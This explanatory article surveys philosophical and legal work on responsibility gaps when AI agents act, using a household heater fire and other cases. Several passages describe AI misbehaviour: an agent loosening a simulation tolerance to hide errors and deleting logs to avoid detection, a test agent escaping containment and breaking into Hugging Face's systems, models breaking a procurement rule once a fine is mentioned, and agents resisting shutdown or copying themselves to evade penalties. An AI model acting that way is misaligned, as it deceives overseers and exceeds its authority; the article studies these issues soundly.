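# Responsibility gaps when AI systems are given authority to act

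## What responsibility is and when it goes missing

A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility to the degree that seems due. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for cases involving machines that learn. In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) finds the same idea in work on autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and medical software, and in older arguments about companies and states. The idea now also matters for AI agents, systems that repeatedly call an AI model and act on its output through tools or devices. People and organisations increasingly give these systems execution authority, meaning the permission and technical power to carry out an action in the world rather than just recommend it.

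An invented household case, adapted from *Physical AI Safety*, a set of design notes by Jang-Woo Wi (2026), helps to separate the issues. A parent tells a home AI agent to turn on the heater in the child's room at bedtime. The heater's maker knows from testing that the heater must not run unattended. It printed that warning in the paper manual, which the parent read once and has forgotten. But the maker left the warning out of the data the heater sends to other devices, so the agent cannot read it. One evening bath time runs late, and nobody is in the room when the agent turns the heater on at the usual hour. A fire starts and also damages the flat next door.

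The parent here is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and a separate company developed the agent. The fire is realistic. In *Keep Warm and Safe This Winter*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that portable heaters were involved in about 1,600 fires a year from 2020 to 2022, with some 70 deaths annually, and it advises people to turn heaters off when they sleep.

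### Kinds of responsibility

"Who was responsible for the fire?" has several answers, because "responsible" covers several relations between a person and an event. Many modern lists of these relations go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military teams that include AI, reproduces a list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, with a question for each kind of responsibility: what made this happen, who must answer for it, who is liable, whose duty was it to do something, and how trustworthy is this person or organisation?

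Causing a harm is the broadest of these relations. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By that test, the agent's command, the parent's instruction, the heater's design and the maker's omission all caused the fire, and nobody has to decide which was the main cause. Causation is generally necessary for moral responsibility but far from sufficient. In law, a person can bear vicarious responsibility without having contributed causally at all, as *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes. The usual example is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong.

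Answerability concerns who can rightly be asked for a justification. The neighbour may ask the parent why a heater was running in an empty room, and may ask the maker why the warning existed only on paper. Either might have a good answer, and the matter could end there. An accountable person is also subject to review and consequences. For example, a safety regulator might investigate the maker and order a recall. Blameworthiness means deserving blame for being at fault. Porter and colleagues hold that a person deserves blame only if the harm came from their own voluntary agency and they fell short of a duty or of the care that others could expect from them.

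Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or suffer punishment, and it does not always require fault. To prove negligence, the neighbour would have to show that the maker owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. Under strict product liability, the maker could owe money for a defective heater even if everyone who worked on it had been careful. So a court may order someone to pay for the flat without deciding whether anyone is to blame.

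These judgements are backward-looking, made after the fire. Responsibility can also be forward-looking, in the form of duties. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) connects the two. A person with an obligation has forward-looking responsibility, and once the time for meeting it has passed, that person becomes a candidate for praise or blame. Before the fire, the maker ought to have declared the limit where an agent could read it, and somebody ought to have made sure an adult was in the room. *What's my role?* lists three ways a role's duty can fail: nobody assigns it, two parties both hold it, or nobody communicates it. The heater case has at least two of these failures. The maker did not communicate the need for supervision to the system that would operate the heater, and nobody had assigned the job of checking the room.

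Assigning a duty badly does not help much either. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. A rule that the parent must sit beside the heater from the moment it comes on would fail the last test if the child is still in the bath, because the parent must also watch the child.

### The control and knowledge conditions

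Philosophers usually give two conditions for deserving blame. The control condition is that the person could have influenced or avoided the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard version, which requires that the person could have done something else. The knowledge condition is that the person foresaw the outcome, or should have. Both conditions presuppose that the candidate for blame is a moral agent, able to respond to moral reasons, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list as a separate requirement. This is why nobody blames a small child for a fire.

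The knowledge condition is the harder of the two to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case similar to the heater. John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But his ignorance may be his own fault, for example if he threw away the operating booklet unread when the gym hired him. Most philosophers think that such ignorance does not fully excuse a person.

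The parent read the manual but forgot what it said. Philosophers disagree about whether forgetting is an excuse. Some hold that a person is blameworthy only if they have the relevant belief consciously in mind when they act, which would excuse the parent, at least in principle. Others reply with the example of a babysitter who forgets an infant's dietary restrictions and serves food the infant is allergic to. She seems blameworthy, even though she, like the parent, knew the relevant fact but didn't have it in mind. Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Most adults who leave a heater on have a general belief that someone might get hurt, but fewer foresee a fire, so requiring the more specific belief would excuse more of them.

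In the heater case, control and knowledge are split among different people, so each has only part of what blame requires. The maker knew the danger but did not choose the hour or know that the room was empty. The parent could have cancelled the instruction at any time but was not thinking of the danger. The agent's developer could have stopped the agent from operating any device without declared limits but knew nothing about this heater.

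### Two definitions of a gap

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2019, Johannes Himmelreich gave what may be the first definition of a responsibility gap in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions, which Da Silva reports with approval. On his definition, a gap exists if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would be responsible for it. A merely minimal agent can form something like beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be morally responsible for what it does.

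Let x be turning on the heater in an empty room. The home agent plausibly meets the first condition. To test the third, imagine a babysitter who switches the heater on and goes downstairs. She would clearly be responsible if she had seen the warning. If she had only the agent's data, she would not have seen it and might not be responsible, although an adult arguably should know better than to leave a heater running near a bed. Whether the third condition is met therefore depends on how much the imagined human knows, which the definition does not specify.

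The second condition causes more trouble. *Physical AI Safety* puts responsibility for the accident on the maker, who knew about the limit and failed to declare it. If that is right, someone is responsible and there is no gap. Someone who thinks there is a gap could answer that the maker is responsible for a defective set of data, not for turning on a heater in an empty room. So the dispute is partly about what x is.

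Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, in a 2018 chapter that Da Silva also draws on, define a gap using degrees of accountability. A gap requires that it seems fitting to hold one or more people to account for something to a certain degree, and that either there is no fitting candidate or the candidates are accountable to an extent that does not match that degree. On this account, the maker's partial fault no longer settles whether there is a gap. Suppose the maker deserves some blame for the omission, the parent a little for forgetting, and the developer a little for letting the agent act on so little information. If their combined blame is still less than seems fitting for the burnt flat, there is a gap, even though all three bear some responsibility.

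This second definition fits the standard cases better. Da Silva's examples include a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals whose own fault was serious enough to justify a penalty in proportion to the disaster. Several people had done something wrong, but there was too little responsibility for the scale of the harm. The definition relies on intuitions about how much responsibility is due, which can be mistaken. Someone who thinks the maker's omission was grave enough to account for the whole fire will see no mismatch in the heater case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either the harm was an accident for which no blame is due, or someone is to blame indirectly, through an earlier choice.

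A flood leaves no responsibility gap on either definition. Suppose a river bursts its banks and ruins the same room, although everyone concerned has taken all reasonable precautions. No agent, minimal or otherwise, caused the damage, so Himmelreich's first condition fails. It is understandable if the family badly wants someone to blame, but it would not be fitting to hold anyone morally responsible, so nothing is missing on the mismatch account. Animals are a harder case for Himmelreich's conditions. A cat that knocks the heater's switch is arguably a minimal agent too, yet few people would say that it had created a responsibility gap.

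### One gap or four

Both definitions treat the gap as a single kind of problem. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four gaps with different sources, and that some can arise from bureaucracies or from software that does not learn. Their "moral accountability" is close to answerability as described above, since it concerns the duty to explain oneself to others.

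| Gap | What goes missing | In the heater case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because AI makes outcomes harder to predict and control and so creates legitimate excuses | The parent, the maker and the developer can each point to something they did not know or control that evening |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The parent cannot explain to the neighbour why the agent went ahead with nobody upstairs |
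| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | None in a private home; one would open if a housing authority ran the agent through a contractor who kept its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in advance | The maker's engineers think their job ended with the printed manual |

Da Silva objects to grouping these gaps under one heading because, he argues, they have different causes and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. If the home agent kept a perfect record of its inputs and reasons, the parent could show the neighbour exactly why the heater came on. That would close the moral accountability gap, but it would still be unclear whether anyone deserved blame. Training the maker's engineers to think about agents might prevent the next fire, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone deserved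 blame for this one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that the four gaps are interconnected, though not identical, so work on one often requires attention to the others. For instance, people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. They seem right about causes. In the heater case, the engineers' narrow view of their job led to the missing warning, which gave the parent and the developer their excuses. But Da Silva is more convincing about remedies. Anyone who proposes to close "the responsibility gap" with better explanations, a compensation fund or a code of practice needs to say which gap their proposal would close.

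### From advising to executing

Suppose the agent could only send a message suggesting that the parent turn on the heater. The parent would have to go upstairs and press the switch. They might notice a blanket against the grille, the warning sticker on the back, or that there was nobody to watch the heater. If they pressed the switch anyway and left, they would have acted just before the fire, with control over the act and a fair chance to foresee the result, so the two conditions for blame could apply to them.

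When the agent executes, that act disappears. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish between a machine's operators and its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, and observe that a fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. The parent is still involved, but through a standing instruction they gave earlier about bedtimes in general. They made no decision about this evening, when the bath ran late. Their permission covered a situation they had not considered, and no later step required them to do so.

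An AI system can go from advising to acting without controlling a heater or other machine, for example by sending an email rather than only drafting it. *Physical AI Safety* also counts calling an outside service, altering a database or sending a message as an action if it changes the world in a way that nobody can undo.

Limiting an AI system to advice does not remove every responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate lost moral accountability with a doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis and makes the decision, but cannot explain to the patient the reasons for the result. The person who acts on the advice may also get too much of the blame, since that person is easy to identify but not necessarily the most at fault. Porter and colleagues describe clinicians who serve as the final safeguard after a long chain of design and deployment decisions, and who risk absorbing all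 the liability for a faulty recommendation.

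## Why an AI system cannot bear responsibility

Most writers on the subject reject the idea of blaming existing AI systems themselves, but they disagree about why. Someone might propose it when the people around a system get too much blame or no one gets enough, because the system took the action, as the home agent did when it turned the heater on. Some of the objections would no longer apply if engineers built a different kind of machine, and others might hold for any machine.

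### The missing penalty

One reason is that nobody can penalize the system for what it did. When an AI agent does damage, the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it, never on the component that selected the action. DeBardeleben (2026) calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*.

His main example is an agent that rescues failing physics simulations on a supercomputer. It can read the error output, change the settings and resubmit the job. Suppose a run keeps failing because of a real physical instability. The agent could loosen the convergence tolerance, the setting that determines how exact a solution must be before the program accepts it. The run would then finish, but the evidence of a problem would disappear. A human scientist could do the same thing, but she knows that she might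 face consequences for it later.

The contrast fits a model of deterrence that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. A person who cares only about costs and benefits breaks a rule when

g > p × F

where g is the gain, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. Suppose that finishing the run by Friday is worth $2,000 to the scientist, that her colleagues have a one-in-twenty chance of noticing the change, and that a finding of misconduct would cost her $200,000 in lost earnings. Her expected penalty is $10,000, so she leaves the tolerance alone. For the agent, g is whatever its training and instructions reward, here a finished run. F is zero, because the agent has no career or savings to lose, and so p × F is zero however large p is. Better monitoring would deter the scientist further. It would not deter the agent at all, although a monitor could still block the change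 or help people to undo it.

Many people would leave the tolerance alone even if they were sure that nobody would notice. We can represent their reluctance, which comes from upbringing, training or conscience, by adding a term m, so that a person breaks the rule only when g > p × F + m. DeBardeleben compares alignment, the work of making a model behave acceptably, to moral formation in people. In these terms, alignment raises m. But when F is zero, only m is left to prevent a violation, and he points out that human societies do not rely on moral formation alone.

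He separates alignment from accountability and liability, because people often treat all three as solutions to the same problem.

| Mechanism | Whom or what it acts on | In the failing simulation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Training makes the agent less likely to loosen the tolerance | The agent still has no stake in the outcome |
| Accountability | A human who holds authority | The scientist leaves the tolerance alone because her future depends on it | It does not carry over to a system without such a future |
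| Liability | The deployer or vendor | The laboratory bears the cost of invalid results, so it has reason to restrict the agent | It reaches the agent only through the controls that the organisation builds |

DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that liability is enough, since the law deals with the airline and the manufacturer and nobody tries to hold an autopilot accountable. He does not want to move blame from the deployer to the machine. But the laboratory makes its own calculation earlier, when it decides what the agent may change. If it doesn't lock the tolerance setting then, its liability will only determine who pays afterwards.

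DeBardeleben applies the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026. An agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. He objects to saying the model "went rogue", because on the available evidence it was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had set. OpenAI had instructed it to attempt advanced exploits, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed.

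### Training in place of punishment

Someone who trusts alignment could reply that a large enough m makes F unnecessary. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In the study, twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing agent, whose instructions included a state rule requiring certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. For an order of toner cartridges, the cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400.

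When the instructions mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve AI models obeyed the rule every time, although Becker's model would predict that every agent breaks it. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely but possible and that the fine was $2,400. This should have made breaking the rule slightly less attractive, yet seven of the AI models obeyed less often. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. Stating a weak fine seems to have made these models treat breaking the rule as something they could pay for rather than something forbidden. Economists had found the same effect in parents who picked their children up late from day care.

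The agents were weighing a fine that the company would have had to pay. DeBardeleben's distinction between predicting a consequence and bearing it applies here. An agent may predict that loosening a tolerance will hide an error in the physics model, and do it anyway because its deployment rewards finished runs.

The results partly support the case for training. Five models followed the rule every time, with or without the small fine, although they had nothing to lose themselves. But for Gemini, a brief note about enforcement undid most of the effect, and neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would keep following the rule. Training also has its own version of p, because developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make low-scoring ones rarer, so a shortcut that the scoring misses can become more common.

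Other researchers have penalised AI agents directly in simulated worlds, with conflicting results. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population by the second round when the researchers let the model choose the costs of punishment. When the researchers set explicit, high costs, every agent moved to a cooperative strategy. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that punished agents in a simulated town did not change their behaviour. However, their study used only one model, and most of the offences came from a single agent whose prompt encouraged conflict. They had also designed the prevention system they compared with punishment. Neither study is conclusive, but together they suggest that penalties can steer a model in some set-ups but can't be assumed to work in general.

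It is also unclear what to punish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a penalty on a whole model, such as withdrawing it from use, would also fall on "innocent" instances. A penalty on a single instance may achieve little if the agent can copy its information elsewhere.

All this concerns deterrence, not blame. A dying man with no money and no family has almost nothing to lose, so F is close to zero for him too, but he is still to blame if he burns down his neighbour's house. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes "sanction incapacity", where nobody can apply a meaningful penalty, from "moral incapacity", where the actor cannot bear moral responsibility. The dying man has only the first. The missing penalty therefore shows that AI systems lack accountability, as DeBardeleben set out to show, but it leaves open whether they could deserve blame. The penalty is missing for present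 systems, but DeBardeleben accepts that a future system might have a lasting interest in its own operation or reputation, and that external penalties might then influence it.

### Reasons without commitment

A language model can produce a justification on request, which makes answerability look more promising for machines. However, the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that the ability to give reasons does not imply that anyone can hold the model responsible. Before language models, anything that could give reasons for its actions could also be held responsible, so nobody needed to check whether the two were separate. A commenter on the post adds that language models cannot make amends or pay penalties, and that they have no continuing existence as a coherent thing.

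In the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 violations, and in 96% of them the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. A manager could therefore usually get an account of why the agent chose the cheap vendor. But the agent could not repay the fine, and an apology would not commit it to acting differently the next day.

The post overstates how closely the ability to give reasons and the ability to bear responsibility used to go together. An eight-year-old can explain why she took money from a drawer, but most people would still hold her less responsible than an adult. So being able to give reasons was never enough for responsibility, and the question is what else it requires.

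Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, answers that it requires commitment. His argument has these steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take an action as one's own.
3. An agent with these capacities has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, lack both capacities.
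5. So these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, which Keshet calls derived intentionality. A faulty thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Similarly, someone who makes a promise understands it as hers and can later recognise that she broke it.

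The paper's title refers to how language models produce text. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word, and a procedure then selects one, often at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to different outputs. Keshet says this randomness does not amount to choice, which seems right but adds little support to his conclusion. He would still deny that the system had chosen anything if the procedure removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token. His argument depends on step 4, the claim that the system's states mean nothing to the system.

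Keshet supports that claim partly by citing the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is never enough for understanding. If Searle is right, no computer could bear responsibility merely by running the right program. Keshet also cites a narrower argument, the symbol grounding problem, which holds that a system trained only on text connects words to other words and never to things. This would matter less for a robot with cameras and hands. Keshet replies that current models that take in images and sound still rely too heavily on text, but engineers might be able to reduce that reliance.

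He also describes training as learning to predict the next token of human text, without using the model's own outputs. For many current models, this is only the first stage. Several of the models Okamoto and colleagues tested also went through large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which the model makes its own attempts and is adjusted according to their scores. That doesn't show that such models have commitments, but a description of the first stage alone can't rule it out.

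Functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, will reject step 4 more directly. On their view, a system with the right internal organisation has the mental states, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that functional organisation alone would not make those states meaningful to the system. Functionalists think nothing further is needed, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share Keshet's view of meaning.

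A more modest version of his point does not depend on that dispute. A model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, and Keshet notes that it treats neither as binding. People are inconsistent too, but others can remind them of what they said and ask them to stand by it. DeBardeleben observes that a call to a language model is often stateless, so nothing carries over from earlier calls unless developers build that in. This obstacle gets smaller as developers give agents longer memories.

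### Vulnerability to blame

Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that the usual focus on knowledge and control is a mistake. Psychological research suggests that people often lack both, since they act on biases they do not notice and sometimes invent their reasons afterwards. Yet people still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant justify this practice partly because blame, and the shame or remorse it causes, can make a person a better agent in future. Blame has this effect only if the person is vulnerable to other people's reactions.

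They compare two cases of a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one, the patient sees a clinician, who may have no idea even in hindsight why she missed the disease. The patient still knows who must answer for it, and the patient's distress may lead her to consult a colleague more often. In the other, the patient uploads test results to an AI system, and a medical professional only occasionally checks samples of its diagnoses. The software feels nothing, and the professional has never met the patient and works in a team whose members are all equally remote from the harm.

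Suppose the medical professional had invented, built and deployed the system alone. She would clearly have to answer to the patient, even if she understood the error no better than the team did. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the gap arises because no vulnerable person stands in the right relation to the patient. In that respect, improving the machine would not close the gap, because it depends on how an organisation arranges its people.

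Vallor and Vierkant's claims about the machine itself are more open to dispute. The philosopher Dane Leigh Gogoshin also justifies the practice of holding agents responsible by its effects, but concludes that a machine which reliably follows moral norms could count as a responsible agent. Vallor and Vierkant reply that the practice aims to develop agents who understand moral reasons, and that a machine's good behaviour depends on its designers' understanding. They borrow the example of an asteroid, which does not become responsible just because someone can steer it away from Earth. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that software could be a moral agent without being responsible, and that people could censure it when it misbehaved. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) objects on similar grounds, and argues that there is little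 value in describing the swatting of a fly as holding it responsible.

Unlike an asteroid, a language model often changes what it does when a prompt gives it a reason, so the asteroid comparison is too simple. But this does not show that the model can feel shame, or that anything is at stake for it. Vallor and Vierkant's argument therefore applies to present machines if, as they assume, those machines are not sentient and do not understand norms. It would not rule out responsibility in a machine that was vulnerable in the relevant way. One reason to doubt that responsibility requires feelings at all is that people already hold corporations responsible.

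### The comparison with corporations

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a well-organised company can bear responsibility in its own right, even though only its employees can feel shame, and that an AI system might one day do so too. He requires moral agency, knowledge and control, the usual conditions for responsibility. He does not require consciousness, which he thinks matters for the separate question of whether an entity has rights for its own sake.

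List argues that an entity must meet the conditions for responsibility before it can be held responsible, even if there would otherwise be a responsibility gap. A hurricane may cause enormous damage for which no human is responsible, but that does not make the hurricane responsible. Companies can meet the conditions through ethics committees and compliance departments, which let outsiders challenge a decision and get a reasoned reply. List sees no barrier in principle to a machine meeting them too, but he held that the systems existing when he wrote did not. He proposed that regulators allow an autonomous system in high-stakes settings only if it is fit to bear responsibility or has legal representatives who take on that responsibility in full.

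List considers the objection that companies respond to moral reasons because there are people in them, whereas a machine has no people in it. He replies that what matters is whether the whole entity responds to reasons, however it does so. This is a fair answer about reasons, but it works less well for penalties. A fine on a ferry company reduces what its shareholders own, and a director may lose her job over it, so the people who make the company's decisions have something to lose. A fine on an AI agent's bank account either costs its owner money, in which case the owner pays the penalty, or costs no person anything.

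*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also objects that transferring liability plausibly fills a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. In the heater case, the agent's developer might sign an agreement to accept liability for any fire. That could settle who pays for the neighbour's flat, but it would not make the fire the developer's fault.

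### Responsibility as a status

The arguments so far all depend on what an AI system is like. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) instead treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers, and asks which of these it would be useful to give to a particular system. A society could then give a system responsibilities without giving it voting rights, for example, and without finding that it is conscious.

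Leibo and colleagues' strongest case is an agent with no owner. Such an agent might earn enough money to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then caused harm, there would be no one to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. A ship can do great damage while its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

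Leibo and colleagues expect that requiring a human or corporate owner for every agent, though simpler, would fail in some cases, because owners die, conceal themselves or argue that they did not control or foresee what the agent did. They suggest a version of the Roman *peculium* for agents that do have owners. The *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings, and it limited the owner's liability. An AI agent could similarly be required to hold capital or insurance before trading.

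Arresting a ship helps pay the victim and gives an owner who wants the ship back a reason to appear in court and take more care in future. If the agent has no owner, the court can still compensate the victim and stop the agent. In the terms used here, this gives the agent liability and a limited kind of accountability, but it does not show that the agent deserves blame, for the same reason that List gives about the hurricane. Leibo and colleagues would reject this distinction because they deny that there is any fact about who is responsible beyond what communities find it useful to say. A court that only needs to decide who pays does not have to resolve that disagreement.

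Deterrence would require the agent to have something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that giving AI systems property rights would achieve this. Suppose an agent holds $10,000, needs the money to keep running, and selects its actions partly to keep running. The prospect of a fine would then carry some weight in its choices. But a penalized agent might clone itself and acquire new credentials, so Leibo and colleagues think the scheme would also need a registration system that makes identities hard to replace.

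DeBardeleben doubts that giving machines a strong interest in self-preservation would make them safer, because such a system might hide its defects or resist shutdown to keep its authority. An agent that cares about the expected penalty, p × F, can reduce it by obeying the rule, but also by lowering p, for instance by deleting the log entry that records the looser tolerance. People also conceal their mistakes to avoid penalties, but an AI system could go further and copy itself to another computer. DeBardeleben concludes that penalties could deter an AI system only if the institutions around it could impose them reliably without giving it new reasons to evade control. This would be especially hard with an agent whose owner has died, since there may be nobody left who watches it or knows how to switch it off.

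## How delegation removes control and foresight

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the people who build or use a machine that learns may not be responsible for what it does, because its learning takes away the control and foresight that responsibility requires. If the AI system cannot deserve blame either, there may be no one to blame for the harm it causes.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* with the usual premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, since everybody knows how candles normally behave. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles don't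 normally explode.

This kind of control depends on prediction. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle fell into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible, because the technician could not predict what a command would do.

The next premise is that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, even in principle. The author of a conventional program writes every statement and can find the one that caused an error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that people cannot read directly, so its makers can only infer what it has learned by testing it. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error after they are sold, so their behaviour comes to depend on places and people the maker has never seen. Errors in such a machine are part of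 how it learns. A human supervisor does not solve the problem if the machine works too fast for the supervisor to follow or has better information.

Matthias concludes that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them. He doesn't propose giving up learning machines, because he thinks people need them for tasks too complex for simpler machines. He wants people to find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

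One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies, meant for places such as poor rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this made false alarms more common. A false alarm does not threaten the patient's life, but it can cause great distress and expense. He says it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for one, because the programmer did the best that anyone could and made the system's limits known. An expert could not check each result either, since a clinic with such an expert would not need the machine.

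### Sparrow's argument about weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender, and asked who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and a system that learns will make choices they never intended. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does when a shell might miss, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible once the weapon really chooses its own targets. He also argues that nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Since he holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that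 armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow thinks that blame is due partly because a human who did what the machine did would immediately face a war-crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a machine unable to respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody blames young children. However, an adult who gave a five-year-old a loaded gun would be to blame for what followed, even though the adult could not predict whom the child would shoot. The comparison suggests that whoever armed the machine may be to blame, even though the machine is not.

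### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Failing to foresee a particular act is different from failing to foresee that acts of that kind will occur. Matthias's cancer example depends on treating the two as the same. Suppose the system wrongly reports cancer in 3% of healthy patients and a clinic tests 2,000 healthy patients a year. Nobody can predict which patients will get a false alarm, but anyone who knows the error rate can expect about 60 of them. The programmer also chose to risk false alarms rather than missed cancers.

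Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a note. If 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, he says, that is no guarantee against errors, and so it does not help to decide who is responsible. But a person can be responsible without such a guarantee, because the knowledge condition covers what they foresaw or should have foreseen, and 60 false alarms a year are easy to foresee. In another note, Matthias allows that a maker might be responsible for selling a type of lift without properly advertising its dangers, but he calls this "a different point". For a patient with a false diagnosis, it is close to her main concern, since she would want to know why the clinic used a system with that error rate and whether anyone had arranged a second test.

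This reply works only if the kind of harm is specific enough, since something might go wrong with any machine. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a care home where robots help residents stand up and adapt to each resident. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders and wrists. No one could have foreseen the lawnmower's effect, but a manager can foresee that a lifting robot may pull too hard. Matthias's argument would have more force if the robot had learned to lock residents in their rooms, because people don't associate that danger with lifting equipment. Unfamiliar kinds of harm are also more likely with a general-purpose AI agent, which can do many more things than a lifting robot.

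### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people hold him responsible for the crash because he chose to drink knowing he would drive home. In what philosophers call tracing, responsibility for a later outcome rests on an earlier choice that was controlled and informed.

The usual examples involve one person at two times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend the idea to several people and to machines. One of their cases is a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot ought to check whether the system will let him do what he should in an emergency. If he doesn't, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for it. But he also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so if he did his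 part and one of them did not, responsibility may trace back to them.

Porter's version compares an autonomous system to a proxy who acts for someone else. She attributes responsibility for the harm to the people who decided to delegate the task, even if they neither controlled nor foresaw the step that caused it. They include the person who delegates on the spot and those who designed, limited and approved the system for that purpose. For Tom's injury, these are the care home's manager and the robot's developers.

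Porter separates this attribution, which identifies whose conduct to judge, from blame. Those people are blameworthy if they were negligent, or if the purpose of delegating did not morally justify the risk they imposed on others. The developers of the lifting robot worked with physical therapists and specialists in ageing, and the robots spare the staff exhausting work. So the manager and the developers may have to explain their decision to Tom without anyone deserving blame for his injury.

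Matthias could object to the comparison with a proxy. If a company sends a courier to deliver a parcel and he robs a bank on the way, the courier is responsible for the robbery, not the company. A human proxy who departs from the task can take over the responsibility, but a machine cannot. When a machine departs from its task, Porter would say that the people who delegated the task are still responsible, and Matthias would say that nobody is. Porter's answer seems better for the kinds of harm that the task makes likely, such as a lifting robot injuring someone, but less convincing for harms unrelated to the task.

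Tracing also has two limits that the example of the drunk driver tends to obscure. One is that a decision to delegate may be reasonable, whereas the driver's earlier choice was already wrong. If a rural clinic's only alternative to the cancer system is no diagnosis at all, the clinic does nothing wrong by installing it, and tracing a false alarm back to that decision leads to someone who chose well.

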